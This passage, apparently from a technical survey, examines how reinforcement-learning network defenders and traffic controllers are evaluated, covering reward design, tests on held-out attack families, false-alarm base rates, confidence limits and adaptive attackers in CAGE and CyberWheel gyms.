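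The standard reward's point values may explain which hosts the agents restored. An agent loses 1 point for restoring a host, 1 point for each step an enterprise host is compromised, and 0.1 points for each step a user host is compromised. If the attacker would go no further, restoring a user host improves the score only if the host would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. Agents trained with this reward restored enterprise hosts 57 times per episode and user hosts 16 times, even though the attacker has to pass through the user hosts first. With the sparse positive reward, the agents restored user hosts 63 times and enterprise hosts 3 times. Bates and colleagues present their lower total as sparing use of a disruptive action, but 66 restorations in 100 steps would still seriously interrupt work in an office.

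Which policy is safer depends on the cost of a disruption. Count each instance of privileged access to an enterprise host or the operational server as one unit of harm, ignore user hosts, and let a disruption of the server cost K units. The harm per episode is then

sparse positive: 1.64 + 0.28K

standard: 29.92 + 0.03K

The sparse policy does less harm than the standard one when K is below about 113, and more when K is above that. If access to a user host also counts as one unit, the break-even point falls to about 47. A company that mainly fears data theft from its enterprise machines would probably choose the sparse policy, while a water utility whose operational server runs the pumps might well choose the standard one.

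For the sparse positive-negative reward, which did best in Yawning Titan, the break-even point is only about 9, roughly a twelfth of 113. Its agents allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode, even though the reward penalized them for disruptions. A designer who chose this reward for its average in Yawning Titan would have had no warning of this.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. If the sparse policy's worst 5% of episodes average 3.11 hosts and its overall average is 1.29, the other 95% average about 1.19, compared with 1.38 for the standard reward by the same calculation. The sparse policy is therefore somewhat better in most episodes and much worse in a few.

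Bates and colleagues also scored all the agents with MiniCAGE's standard reward. By mean score, the standard agents came first at −0.99 per step, just ahead of the sparse positive-negative agents at −1.01, while the sparse positive agents scored −1.37. By median, both sparse policies were ahead, at about −0.96 against −1.09 for the standard agents. Agents should do well on the reward they were trained on, but the ground-truth score isn't neutral either, because it counts compromised hosts, which is close to what the sparse positive reward trains agents to avoid.

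They suggest that the extra disruptions may come from too little exploration in training, which better settings might fix. Alternatively, the best way to protect the server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near the target, a strategy they consider untenable in practice. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far the advice on rewards carries

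Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers justify the reward in terms of the defensive goal, avoid unnecessary point values, and prefer sparse rewards for a few situations that the agent can reach. If a large network makes learning too hard, they suggest starting with a small one and scaling up. The advice on sparse rewards is reasonable but has little independent support, because the two studies it cites are by Bates and colleagues, who also helped write the workshop paper.

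None of these experiments involved a traffic controller. A sparse reward for one might give +1 for every second in which almost no malicious traffic reaches the server and every legitimate user gets the promised throughput. The designer would no longer have to decide how much weight to give a malicious byte relative to a legitimate one. But the controller would lose the same point for a small leak as for a flood, and one that can't yet distinguish malicious flows from legitimate ones might rarely earn a point.

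Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 in the Cyberwheel gym, set up with 15 hosts. The defender could place a decoy, remove one, or do nothing. The human experts' reward subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy. The model's first version added 20 points for this, and its second subtracted 5 points for either placing a decoy or doing nothing.

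They judged the agents by the number of steps before the attacker first did damage, which was not part of the reward. Against the standard attacker, the agent that earned points for decoys learned to place far more of them than the others did, but the extra decoys did not delay the damage any longer. In 95% of episodes it held the attacker off for at least 11 steps, compared with 15 for the agent trained on the experts' reward.

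Mukherjee and colleagues test against three attackers that behave identically, including one they call "stealthy" and one they call "aggressive". The labels change only the points that the defender gains or loses for the attacker's actions during training. The model's second version did better than the experts against the "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers (18 and 15 steps versus 13 and 10), so they suggest switching between defenders according to the attacker. Because the attackers behave the same way, the results can't show which defender suits which attacker. Each figure also rests on 50 test episodes, so the worst 5% is two or three episodes.

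### Checks to run on a trained controller

The designer first needs a measure of harm that doesn't use the training reward. For a defence agent in a gym, this can be the ground-truth score, with different weights for different machines if some matter more. For a traffic controller, the designer can use the labels in the attack catalogue to calculate the share of malicious bytes that got through and the share of benign bytes that the controller dropped. Neither figure should come from the scorer, because its errors would then affect both the reward and the check. The designer can save the controller at intervals during training and plot reward and harm side by side. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against subtracting one from the other unless they share a scale, since changing the units changes the gap.

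Counting actions is easy and often the most informative check. Hicks and colleagues recommend recording what the blue agent does and where, how often the attacker hits hosts, which hosts it hits, and what kind of attack it uses. In MiniCAGE, these counts showed that the agent neglected user machines, which was not visible in the average reward. For a controller like Jarvis-SDN, the equivalent is counting how often it chooses each of the eleven drop levels, separately for benign traffic and each kind of attack. If the counts for benign and malicious flows are similar, the controller is throttling both alike.

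Such counts need a baseline, and McFadden and colleagues advise testing an agent that picks its actions at random. In one of their experiments, on disguising malware, random choices accounted for much of the performance, so the results came more from the available actions than from the learned policy. Two other useful baselines for a traffic controller are one that drops all traffic and one that drops none.

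The usual measure of bad episodes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which for harm is

CVaR₅% = average harm over the worst 5% of episodes

With 1,000 test episodes, this measure is the average of the worst 50. It is just as useful for traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a higher average reward there can hide longer worst-case delays and more safety violations. Someone should also examine those 50 episodes, because a single weakness may account for most of them.

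Retraining a controller with a different random seed can produce a very different policy. In Yawning Titan's 50-host network with random turn order, the 25 agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward lost 18.04 hosts on average, but the best agent lost 0.94. McFadden and colleagues found that 44 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not adequately examine this variation. They recommend at least 5 training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

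A common summary of the spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. Bates and colleagues use it, but they first standardise each run's average reward:

R′ = (R − μ)/σ

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same runs, standardising removes the size of the spread. Runs that score 1, 2 and 3 then look as consistent as runs that score 10, 20 and 30. Even without standardising, the interquartile range can hide a very bad run. Suppose five traffic controllers let through 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 30% of malicious bytes. The interquartile range is one percentage point, even though one of the five controllers is useless. With so few runs, it is better to publish every result. A team that deploys only its best run should test it again on new episodes, because the best score is usually partly due to luck.

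Finally, a controller may depend on the timing in its simulator. McFadden and colleagues trained a MiniCAGE defender that always moved before the attacker, then reversed the order without retraining it. Its score, where 0 is perfect, fell from −17.2 to −72.7. Defenders trained with a random order scored −28.4 when the attacker moved first. Bates and colleagues recommend testing with a random order by default, since real attackers don't wait for the defender to move. A traffic controller needs a similar test with delays between its decision to block a flow and the switch applying the new rule.

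## Testing the score on attacks it was not trained on

A controller can pass every check so far and still miss an attack that isn't in its catalogue. To look for this weakness, the designer runs a held-out test, which uses recorded attacks that were kept out of training. The result depends heavily on how similar the held-out attacks are to the training attacks.

### Variants, relatives and new kinds of attack

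A variant is a known attack with different settings or a disguise, such as a password guesser that splits its packets into fragments. A relative applies the same idea with a different tool or to a different target. If the catalogue contains password guessing against remote login, password guessing against file transfer is a relative. A new kind of attack has no counterpart in the catalogue. For example, a port scan is new to a controller that trained only on floods and password guessing.

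Zaro originally planned to imitate new attacks by altering and blending recordings of known ones, and added held-out families only to check that the imitations behaved like new attacks, which they did not. At a false positive rate of 1%, four detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered flows, even when the alteration roughly doubled a typical feature. When Zaro removed whole families from training, average detection of those families was between 22.8% and 76.2%. A detector's score on variants of known attacks is therefore a poor guide to its score on new families.

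Some variants are hard to detect too, especially when the attacker organises the attack differently. *KnowML* (2025) tested detectors whose designers assumed each attack comes from a single machine. The detectors did poorly against attacks spread over several machines, even though these sent much more traffic and should have been easier to notice.

The term "zero-day" blurs these distinctions. In the security industry, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 937 records of such flaws and concluded that the flaw is usually new but the attack follows a familiar pattern. Their example is Log4Shell, a flaw that was in a common logging library for more than eight years. Attackers used it for a long-standing goal, running their own code on other people's machines. The evidence that the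 behaviour was familiar comes mainly from 42 incidents they examined for this purpose, since the two large databases in the review record flaws rather than traffic. A zero-day attack may therefore look like a known attack or ordinary traffic to a controller that reads packet counts.

### How to run a held-out test

Zaro's procedure for detectors extends to a controller like Jarvis-SDN as follows.

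1. Sort the catalogue into families by how the attacks work, before seeing any results.
2. Remove one whole family from the recordings used for training and from those used to choose thresholds and weights.
3. Retrain the scorer, then retrain the controller with the new scorer.
4. Use separate benign traffic to set the alarm threshold at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%.
5. Replay the removed family and record what share of its bytes gets through, along with the share of benign bytes that the controller drops.
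6. Put the family back, remove the next one and repeat, with several random seeds for each family.

With six families and five seeds, this means training 30 scorers and 30 controllers. Training detectors alone takes little compute. Zaro's main experiments, with four detectors and five seeds, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor.

Sorting the attacks by tool or target instead of by method makes the test easier to pass. If guessing passwords for two different services counts as two families, removing one from training still leaves a very similar attack there.

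The results need a separate line for each attack family, because an overall score can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) removed botnet and infiltration traffic from the CICIDS2017 training data. Every model then missed all 159 test flows from those two families. The weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the benign and malicious classes weighted by class size, still stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign.

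Another common summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a detector rates a random attack flow as more suspicious than a random benign one. One of Zaro's detectors had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans it had not trained on, but caught only 10% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It rated most of the scans as more suspicious than most benign flows, but less suspicious than the top 1% of benign flows.

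For a defence agent in a cyber gym, the equivalent of a held-out family is an attacker whose strategy the agent has never faced. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes a tool for simulating attacks and defences, tests its agents on unfamiliar attacker strategies and network layouts. The paper notes that reinforcement learning researchers don't usually test an agent on problems other than the one it trained on.

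### The held-out test of Jarvis-SDN

Mudgerikar and colleagues removed three attacks from training: FTP-Patator, which guesses file-transfer passwords, and the slow denial-of-service tools SlowLoris and SlowHTTPTest. They kept the similar attacks SSH-Patator, which guesses remote-login passwords, and Hulk and GoldenEye, which are also denial-of-service tools. They describe the test as covering known attacks with minor modifications and new attacks that use similar concepts, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

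The evaluation measured accuracy on single one-second intervals, then on whole one-minute episodes with added noise. An episode counts as flagged if the scorer flags any interval in it. All figures are percentages.

| Scorer | Intervals correct | Episodes correct | Malicious episodes caught | Benign episodes wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 53.22 | 44.88 | 100 | 99.2 |
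| Random forest | 53.40 | 44.88 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Deep network | 70.28 | 59.55 | 100 | 72.8 |
| DQN | 59.48 | 73.77 | 94 | 42.4 |

Every scorer did far worse on single intervals of the unfamiliar attacks than on those of known attacks, where accuracy ranged from 88% to 99.9%. Mudgerikar and colleagues infer that many seconds of the unfamiliar attacks look like benign traffic. They prefer the episode results, in which the DQN has by far the fewest false alarms.

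The episode columns also reveal the make-up of the test set. If m is the share of malicious episodes, then

accuracy = m × (detection rate) + (1 − m) × (1 − false positive rate)

For the DQN this is 0.7377 = 0.94m + 0.576(1 − m), so m is about 0.444. The other rows give the same value. A program that flagged every episode would be right 44.4% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the two tree methods. A program that flagged nothing would be right 55.6% of the time, which is better than the tree methods and within four points of the deep network.

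The high false positive rates can't be due to the attacks being unfamiliar, since they concern benign traffic. The added noise and the rule for flagging episodes are more likely causes. If a scorer wrongly flags a share q of benign seconds, and its errors are independent, it flags this share of benign one-minute episodes:

1 − (1 − q)⁶⁰

A q of 0.9% would produce the DQN's 42.4%, and a q of 7.7% would produce the trees' 99.2%. The true values of q are probably higher, because seconds from the same flow resemble one another.

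The same rule inflates the detection rate. A scorer that flags only one second of a steady 60-second attack is credited with detecting the episode, even though 98% of the attack traffic reaches the server. Mudgerikar and colleagues report the held-out test only for the scorers. To measure protection, they would have had to run the full controller on the held-out attacks and report the share of malicious bytes that got through.

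The comparison between the DQN and the deep network is also incomplete, because each has only one detection rate and one false positive rate. Making the deep network less sensitive until it caught 94% of attacks, as the DQN does, would lower its 72.8% false positive rate, perhaps below the DQN's. Zaro avoids this problem by fixing the false positive rate in advance.

Nor is there a separate result for each attack. Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, provide one for the two slow attacks. They removed both from training, along with botnet traffic, and kept Hulk and GoldenEye. Their two neural networks each caught 37% of SlowLoris flows, but only 3% and 8% of SlowHTTPTest flows, and no botnet traffic. Sharing the label "denial of service" with attacks in the catalogue was not much help. (Xu and Liu used the original release of the dataset, in which many SlowHTTPTest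 and botnet flows are failed connections.)

### From the test set to a live network

Few networks carry traffic that is 44% malicious. The share of alarms that are real depends on the share of malicious episodes π, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f:

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

In the Jarvis-SDN test set, about 64% of the DQN's alarms were real, but that share would fall to about 2% if 1% of episodes were malicious. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 would be attacks, and the DQN would catch 94 of them. It would also flag 42.4% of the 9,900 benign episodes, producing about 4,200 false alarms.

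For half of the alarms to be real, the DQN would have to keep its detection rate while flagging no more than 94 benign episodes, which means lowering its false positive rate from 42.4% to 0.95%. The tree methods flag nearly everything, so about 1% of their alarms would be real, the same as for random alarms.

### Other detectors on unfamiliar attacks

Testing detectors on attacks they have no record of is older than learned controllers. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) examined the common claim that signature tools can't detect zero-day attacks. He tested Snort, a program that compares traffic with written rules, on 356 severe attacks using an old official rule set. Snort detected an average of 17% of the 183 attacks that were new to the rules, and 54% of the 173 that the rules could in theory have covered. After considering how easily the relevant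 rules set off false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, Holm conservatively estimated the zero-day detection rate at 8.2%.

Rules can catch new attacks because attackers may exploit a new flaw with an old technique. Esler (2013) wrote in *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to the Snort mailing list, that his colleagues at the security company Sourcefire quite often found that an existing rule already covered a new vulnerability. They called this "prior coverage".

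Holm's results also show that including an attack in the catalogue doesn't guarantee protection against it. Snort missed nearly half of the attacks that its rules could have covered.

The results for learned detectors are less regular. Zaro's table below shows the percentage of flows from held-out attack families detected at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over five seeds. Of the three detectors, XGBoost combines many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The other two are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer.

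| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

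The first two rows show that training on one kind of attack can help detect a similar kind without the reverse being true. The neural networks recognised every distributed attack after training on ordinary denial of service, but they missed about 96% of ordinary denial of service after training on the distributed kind. A designer can't tell from the names of two families whether training on one will protect against the other.

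The average also depends on how the families are weighted. When Zaro weighted them by their number of test flows, the forest's average rose from 76.2% to 85.1% and XGBoost's from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the two denial-of-service families contain most of the flows.

No type of model is consistently better on unfamiliar attacks. Trees did best in Zaro's tests, which used 82 features per flow, while the deep network did best on single intervals in Jarvis-SDN's test, which used four features. Results for the same attack family can also conflict. Zaro's random forest detected 94% of unfamiliar botnet flows, while every model in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* detected none. The two experiments used different alarm thresholds and features, and Zaro used corrected data. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

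The same model can get different results on attack families with the same name in different datasets. When Zaro repeated the experiment on a 2018 dataset from the same institute, XGBoost's detection of unfamiliar password guessing rose from 4.2% to 100%. The forest's average over all families rose to 83.3%, while the convolutional network's stayed low at 28.5%.

Tools that security teams tune by hand also perform worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that detection fell by about two thirds on attacks that were not seen during tuning. The drop was about the same for single rules and for a method that combined several signals.

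In contrast to these results, *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) claims 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.21%. But the researchers created the test labels by measuring distances between data points and labelling everything beyond a threshold as zero-day. A high score therefore shows that the system reproduces this distance rule, not that the flows beyond the threshold were attacks or that the system would catch an attack within the threshold.

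### When the network is new too

Zaro changes the attack but not the network. A designer who plans to use a controller on another network needs to know what happens when both change. Researchers usually test this by training on one dataset and testing on another.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on traffic from one set of industrial devices and tested them on two other networks. The detectors' good scores on the first network did not carry over to the others. Port numbers identify the program a packet is for. Hakim and colleagues had grouped them into broad categories to stop the detectors from memorising particular numbers, but the best detectors relied mainly on the categories as a shortcut instead. The most influential category was 96 to 435 times as common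 in the training network's attack traffic as in that of the other two.

They also found that changing the mix of traffic in the test could reverse which of the two new networks looked harder. The order could differ between a test with equal amounts of malicious and benign traffic and one with the natural mix, in which 7% to 11% of traffic was malicious.

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on each of two datasets and tested them on the other. The random forest was the best model within each dataset, but its performance fell sharply on the other dataset, whichever one it was trained on. Part of the drop may be due to the test itself, because the two datasets shared only seven features.

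Jarvis-SDN's scorer doesn't take port numbers as input, so it can't learn to use them as a shortcut. It does learn what volume of traffic is normal, and that can differ between networks. A login page that sends back 2 kilobytes on one network may send back 2 megabytes on another. If a controller fails against new attacks on a new network, the designer should therefore replay benign traffic and known attacks there before attributing the failure to the new attacks.

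### How many families make a convincing test

Zaro tested unfamiliar denial-of-service attacks on 5,000 flows per random seed, but this sample is less informative than its size suggests, because flows from the same family are so alike that a detector often catches most of them or hardly any. Zaro's transformer caught 88.2% of unfamiliar botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans with two seeds and less than 26% with the other three.

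Statisticians adjust for this kind of similarity with an effective sample size. For n flows in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two flows in the same group,

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a test has six attack families of 2,000 flows each. If the within-family correlation ρ is 0.5, the 12,000 flows give about as much information as 12 independent attacks. If ρ is 0.9, they give about as much as 7. So the number of families matters much more than the number of flows.

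This limits what even a perfect result can establish. Suppose the designer counts a family as stopped if the controller lets through at most 5% of its bytes. If a share θ of all families would get past the controller, the chance that it stops all k families in a test is (1 − θ)ᵏ. The largest θ that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, all stopped | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
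| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A controller that stops three of three held-out families could still fail on up to 63% of families. To lower that limit to 5%, it would have to stop 59 of 59, or at least 92 of 93. CICIDS2017 labels only 14 kinds of attack, and several are closely related. The three attacks that Mudgerikar and colleagues removed come from two families, so even stopping all three would have been weak evidence.

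The uncertainty is even greater when a detector fails on some families. If stopping a family means catching at least 90% of its flows, Zaro's random forest stops three of six families, and its true failure rate could be as high as 85% at 95% confidence. Holm's test gives a much more precise estimate for Snort. If each of his 183 new attacks counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% detection rate is about 12% to 22%.

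All these calculations assume that future attacks are drawn in the same way as the tested ones, which is probably untrue. People who record attacks tend to use tools that are easy to get and run, and an attacker who learns what a controller blocks will choose something else. The true failure rate can therefore be above the calculated limit, however many attack families the controller has stopped.

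A family is also no longer held out once the designer uses it to make decisions. If a controller fails on port scans and the designer adjusts the features until it passes, the port scans have become part of the training process. Reserving a few families for a single test at the end helps prevent this. Each round of the procedure also trains a new controller, so the results measure the training method. They don't directly measure the controller that goes into use, which has normally been trained on all the families.

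### Anomaly detection as a remedy

Researchers often respond to these failures by proposing anomaly detection, which needs no catalogue of known attacks. Xu and Liu's results seem to support the idea. They trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around benign traffic and flags whatever falls outside. It caught 65% of the flows from their three held-out attacks, compared with 17.5% and 19.5% for the neural networks. Its false positive rate was about 7%, so if 1% of flows were malicious, about 9% of its alarms would be for malicious flows.

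But this detector never trains on any attack, so the attacks in the neural networks' training data are as new to it as the held-out ones. It caught 1% of port scans, 1% of password guessing against file transfer, and 0.1% of password guessing against remote login. If Xu and Liu had held out these three attacks instead, the detector would have looked useless.

Xu and Liu's second anomaly detector, the local outlier factor, flags points that lie in sparser regions than their neighbours. By their own counts, it caught 5,043 of 13,261 held-out attack flows, or 38%, and flagged 16% of the benign ones. They report that it caught 83.7% of the attacks, but that figure is the share of benign flows it correctly let through.

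Zaro compared anomaly detectors with detectors trained on other attacks, all at a false positive rate of 1%. An isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows across the six families. An autoencoder, which flags traffic that it can't reconstruct accurately, caught 4.6%. Both did worse on average than any of the four detectors trained on other attacks. Zaro explains that benign traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to set off an alarm.

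The objection about false alarms goes back at least to Stefan Axelsson's *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000). As *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises it, even a 1% false positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that rate would produce 10,000. The same paper attributes a related objection to Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), that a model trained on benchmark data rarely copes with the variety of real traffic.

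Login records from a real organisation illustrate both objections. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* applied its methods to these records, which included break-ins staged by a red team. Signals for detecting new behaviour went off 32,000 times a day, because millions of legitimate logins were also the first by a particular user on a particular machine. When up to 100 false alarms a day were allowed, the standard methods found none of the 169 red-team cases. A version with an added neural network raised one useful alert, which covered 19 of them.

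Anomaly detection can still help if responding to a false alarm does little harm. Suppose 1% of flows are malicious and none of the attacks are in the catalogue. Out of 10,000 flows, Zaro's isolation forest would catch about 10 of the 100 attacks and raise 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real. That is too few to justify dropping the flagged flows, but about ten times better than picking flows at random. The controller could let the flagged flows pass and send copies to a monitor. If an analyst finds an attack in the copies, the recording can be added to the catalogue and used to train the next version of the controller.

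## Testing the controller against attackers that adapt

A held-out attack is new to the controller, but whoever recorded it knew nothing about that controller. A real opponent can try one approach, see it fail and try another. If 5% of attack families would get past a controller, it has a 95% chance of stopping a family picked at random. But an attacker who tries 20 families, with independent results, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

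An adaptive attacker changes its behaviour in response to the defender it faces. According to *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), researchers instead evaluate defence agents almost exclusively against scripted attackers with fixed behaviour. The paper adds that the review by McFadden and colleagues lists testing against a fixed attacker among the field's most common evaluation pitfalls.

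### Average score, worst score and exploitability

Let U(d, a) be the average return of defender d against attacker a, where higher is better for the defender. Over a fixed list of m attackers, a tester can report

average score = [U(d, a₁) + … + U(d, aₘ)] / m

worst score = min U(d, a), over the attackers in the list

Exploitability goes beyond the list. It is the defender's loss when the attacker it expects, a₀, is replaced by the attacker that does best against it, known as the best response:

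exploitability = U(d, a₀) − min U(d, a), over every attacker the simulator allows

The invented returns below show why the choice matters. A return of 0 is perfect.

| Defender | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10 | −12 | −80 | −34 | −80 |
| B | −35 | −40 | −45 | −40 | −45 |

Defender A has the better average, so it is the right choice if the three attackers are equally common and never change. But an opponent who finds out that A is in use will behave like attacker 3, and then B is better.

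The ranking can reverse again when the defenders face attackers that aren't on the list. Suppose a tester trains a new attacker against each defender, and A scores −85 and B scores −130 against them. If both defenders expected attacker 1, A's exploitability is at least 75 and B's is at least 95. B looked safer only because no attacker on the list was suited to beating it.

Evaluations should always report the worst score alongside exploitability, because a defender that scores −500 against every attacker has an exploitability of zero but performs too poorly to use.

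### Swapping the attackers in CAGE 2

The easiest step towards an adaptive test is to train a defender against one scripted attacker and test it against another. CAGE 2, the second public challenge built on CybORG, includes two scripted attackers. B-line starts with a map of the network and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore the network one subnet at a time. Scores are total penalties, including 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server, so 0 is perfect.

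*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports this test for several defenders. Two of them, SR and AK, trained against B-line and received much the same information, encoded as 27 numbers for SR and 53 bits for AK. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

| Defender | Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
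| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR | B-line | −12.95 | −269.64 |
| AK | B-line | −14.43 | −145.26 |
| Meander specialist | Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |

SR has the best score against B-line and by far the worst against Meander. It beats AK by 1.5 points against B-line but trails it by 124 against Meander, so AK would have the better average if more than about 1.2% of attackers behaved like Meander and the rest like B-line. SR's lead over AK against B-line is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck, but its deficit against Meander is far too large for that. A designer who compared the two only on B-line, the training attacker, would have chosen SR.

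The Meander specialist loses only 7 points when the attacker changes. Foley and colleagues suggest that an exploring attacker forces the defender to learn a wider range of responses. B-line takes nearly the same route every time, so a defender can do well by memorising it.

To fix this, they combined specialist defenders under a controller that identifies the attacker on the fourth step and hands over to the matching specialist. The controller identified both attackers correctly in every test episode, and one combined version scored −13.00 against B-line and −17.56 against Meander. One version of the controller classifies an attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in its first four steps. These scores depend on the attacker continuing to behave as it did in those steps. An attacker that looked like B-line for four steps and then explored would face the B-line specialist for the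 rest of the episode, but the experiments included no such attacker.

*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Ramamurthy and Dhir, 2025) repeated the swap with a defender that reads the network as a graph of connected machines. The defender scored −15.93 against B-line after training only against Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training only against B-line. These losses are far smaller than those of SR and AK.

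Ramamurthy and Dhir don't report how these two defenders scored against the attackers they trained on, so it is unclear how much the swap itself lowered their scores. The closest comparison in their paper is an earlier design from Cardiff University, with a separate defender for each attacker. Those defenders scored −13.23 against B-line and −16.28 against Meander. The gaps of 2.7 and 4.5 points reflect both the swap and the difference in design. Another of their graph-based defenders trained against both attackers and scored −41.78 against B-line, much worse than the one that hadn't trained against B-line. Training against an attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a good score against it.

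The Cardiff defenders also failed against the same attackers they had faced in training when Ramamurthy and Dhir listed the same hosts in a different order. Their scores fell to −699 and −521, a failure that testing with different attackers would not reveal.

Swapping B-line and Meander is also a mild test. Both attackers have the same actions and the same target, so they count as related attacks in the sense used for held-out attacks. A scripted attacker may also be too weak for the network. On a network of 1,000 hosts, one of Ramamurthy and Dhir's defenders scored −2.40 against Meander, better than any defender above scored on 13 hosts. Ramamurthy and Dhir take this as a sign that good attackers are hard to design for large networks, and the score is little evidence of the defender's quality.

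### Training an attacker against each defender

Masukawa and colleagues replaced the scripted attacker with one that learns. Their system, Trident, uses three language models. One summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second writes a plan, and a third turns the plan into a short program that controls the attacker for a whole episode. The program then runs against a working defender. The planner, a small model with 7 billion parameters, is trained with a reward based on points for successful and failed steps in the log. The other two models and the defender stay fixed.

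They trained a separate planner for each of five defenders. Four protect the military network in CAGE 4, where each of five blue agents observes only part of it. GNN processes the network as a graph, HMARL3 and HMARL4 are versions of a defender that divides the job into subtasks, and MARL trains each blue agent only on its own observations. The fifth is the standard defender in CyberWheel, the gym that Mukherjee and colleagues used to compare rewards. The returns below are averaged over three runs, each with 500 episodes in CAGE 4 or 188 in CyberWheel.

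| Defender | Return against the default attacker | Return against Trident | Points lost | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNN | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | 36 | 4,539 | 99% |

The headline figure, 628%, is the average of the four CAGE 4 percentages. Every defender did much worse than expected from its score against the default attacker, which is strong evidence that those scores poorly predict performance against an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

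Training accounts for much of the damage. The average change was 183% with the same planner before training. Even that comparison favored the untrained planner, because Masukawa and colleagues left out runs in which its program crashed but counted such failures against Trident.

But the four CAGE 4 defenders ranked in the same order against the default attacker and Trident, with HMARL3 best, followed by MARL, GNN and HMARL4. The gaps between them changed. HMARL4 trailed GNN by 739 points against the default attacker but by only 158 against Trident, which could be chance given the variation between runs. Someone who tested these four against only the default attacker would have picked the same defender, but would have badly overestimated how well it would do against Trident.

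### What a percentage change in a negative return means

A quantity that can't fall below zero, such as the number of healthy machines, can drop by at most 100%. Returns in CAGE 4 are negative and have no such floor, so a change of 628% is possible. A change of that size doesn't mean the attacker compromised 628% more machines or that the defenders became seven times less secure.

If a return of zero means that the defender received no penalties, GNN's penalties rose to 10.3 times their earlier level, HMARL3's to 6.4 times and HMARL4's to 2.4 times. These multiples depend heavily on the starting point. HMARL4 has the smallest percentage change mainly because it was already doing badly, even though it lost almost twice as many points as HMARL3.

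The percentage also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. If CAGE 4 gave every defender one extra point per step, or 500 points per episode, no ranking would change. But GNN's return would go from 298 to −1,584, a change of 632% instead of 930%, and the average change over the four defenders would be 398% instead of 628%.

The published 628% is an average of the defenders' percentage changes, with each weighted equally. Averaging the returns first gives a fall from −362 to −1,723, or 376%. This figure gives more weight to HMARL4, whose penalties were large to begin with.

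For CyberWheel, the starting return is positive, and the evaluation measures how well the defender uses decoys. The 99% loss therefore means that the defender earned almost no points from decoys, not that the attacker took 99% of the servers.

Trident's training reward provides separate evidence that the CAGE 4 losses reflect real progress by the attacker. The reward counts steps such as gaining control of a machine, and across episodes this count rose as the defender's return fell, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94. Counts of compromised hosts, like those Bates and colleagues used, would be easier to interpret than either the reward or the return.

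### A trained attacker finds only a lower bound

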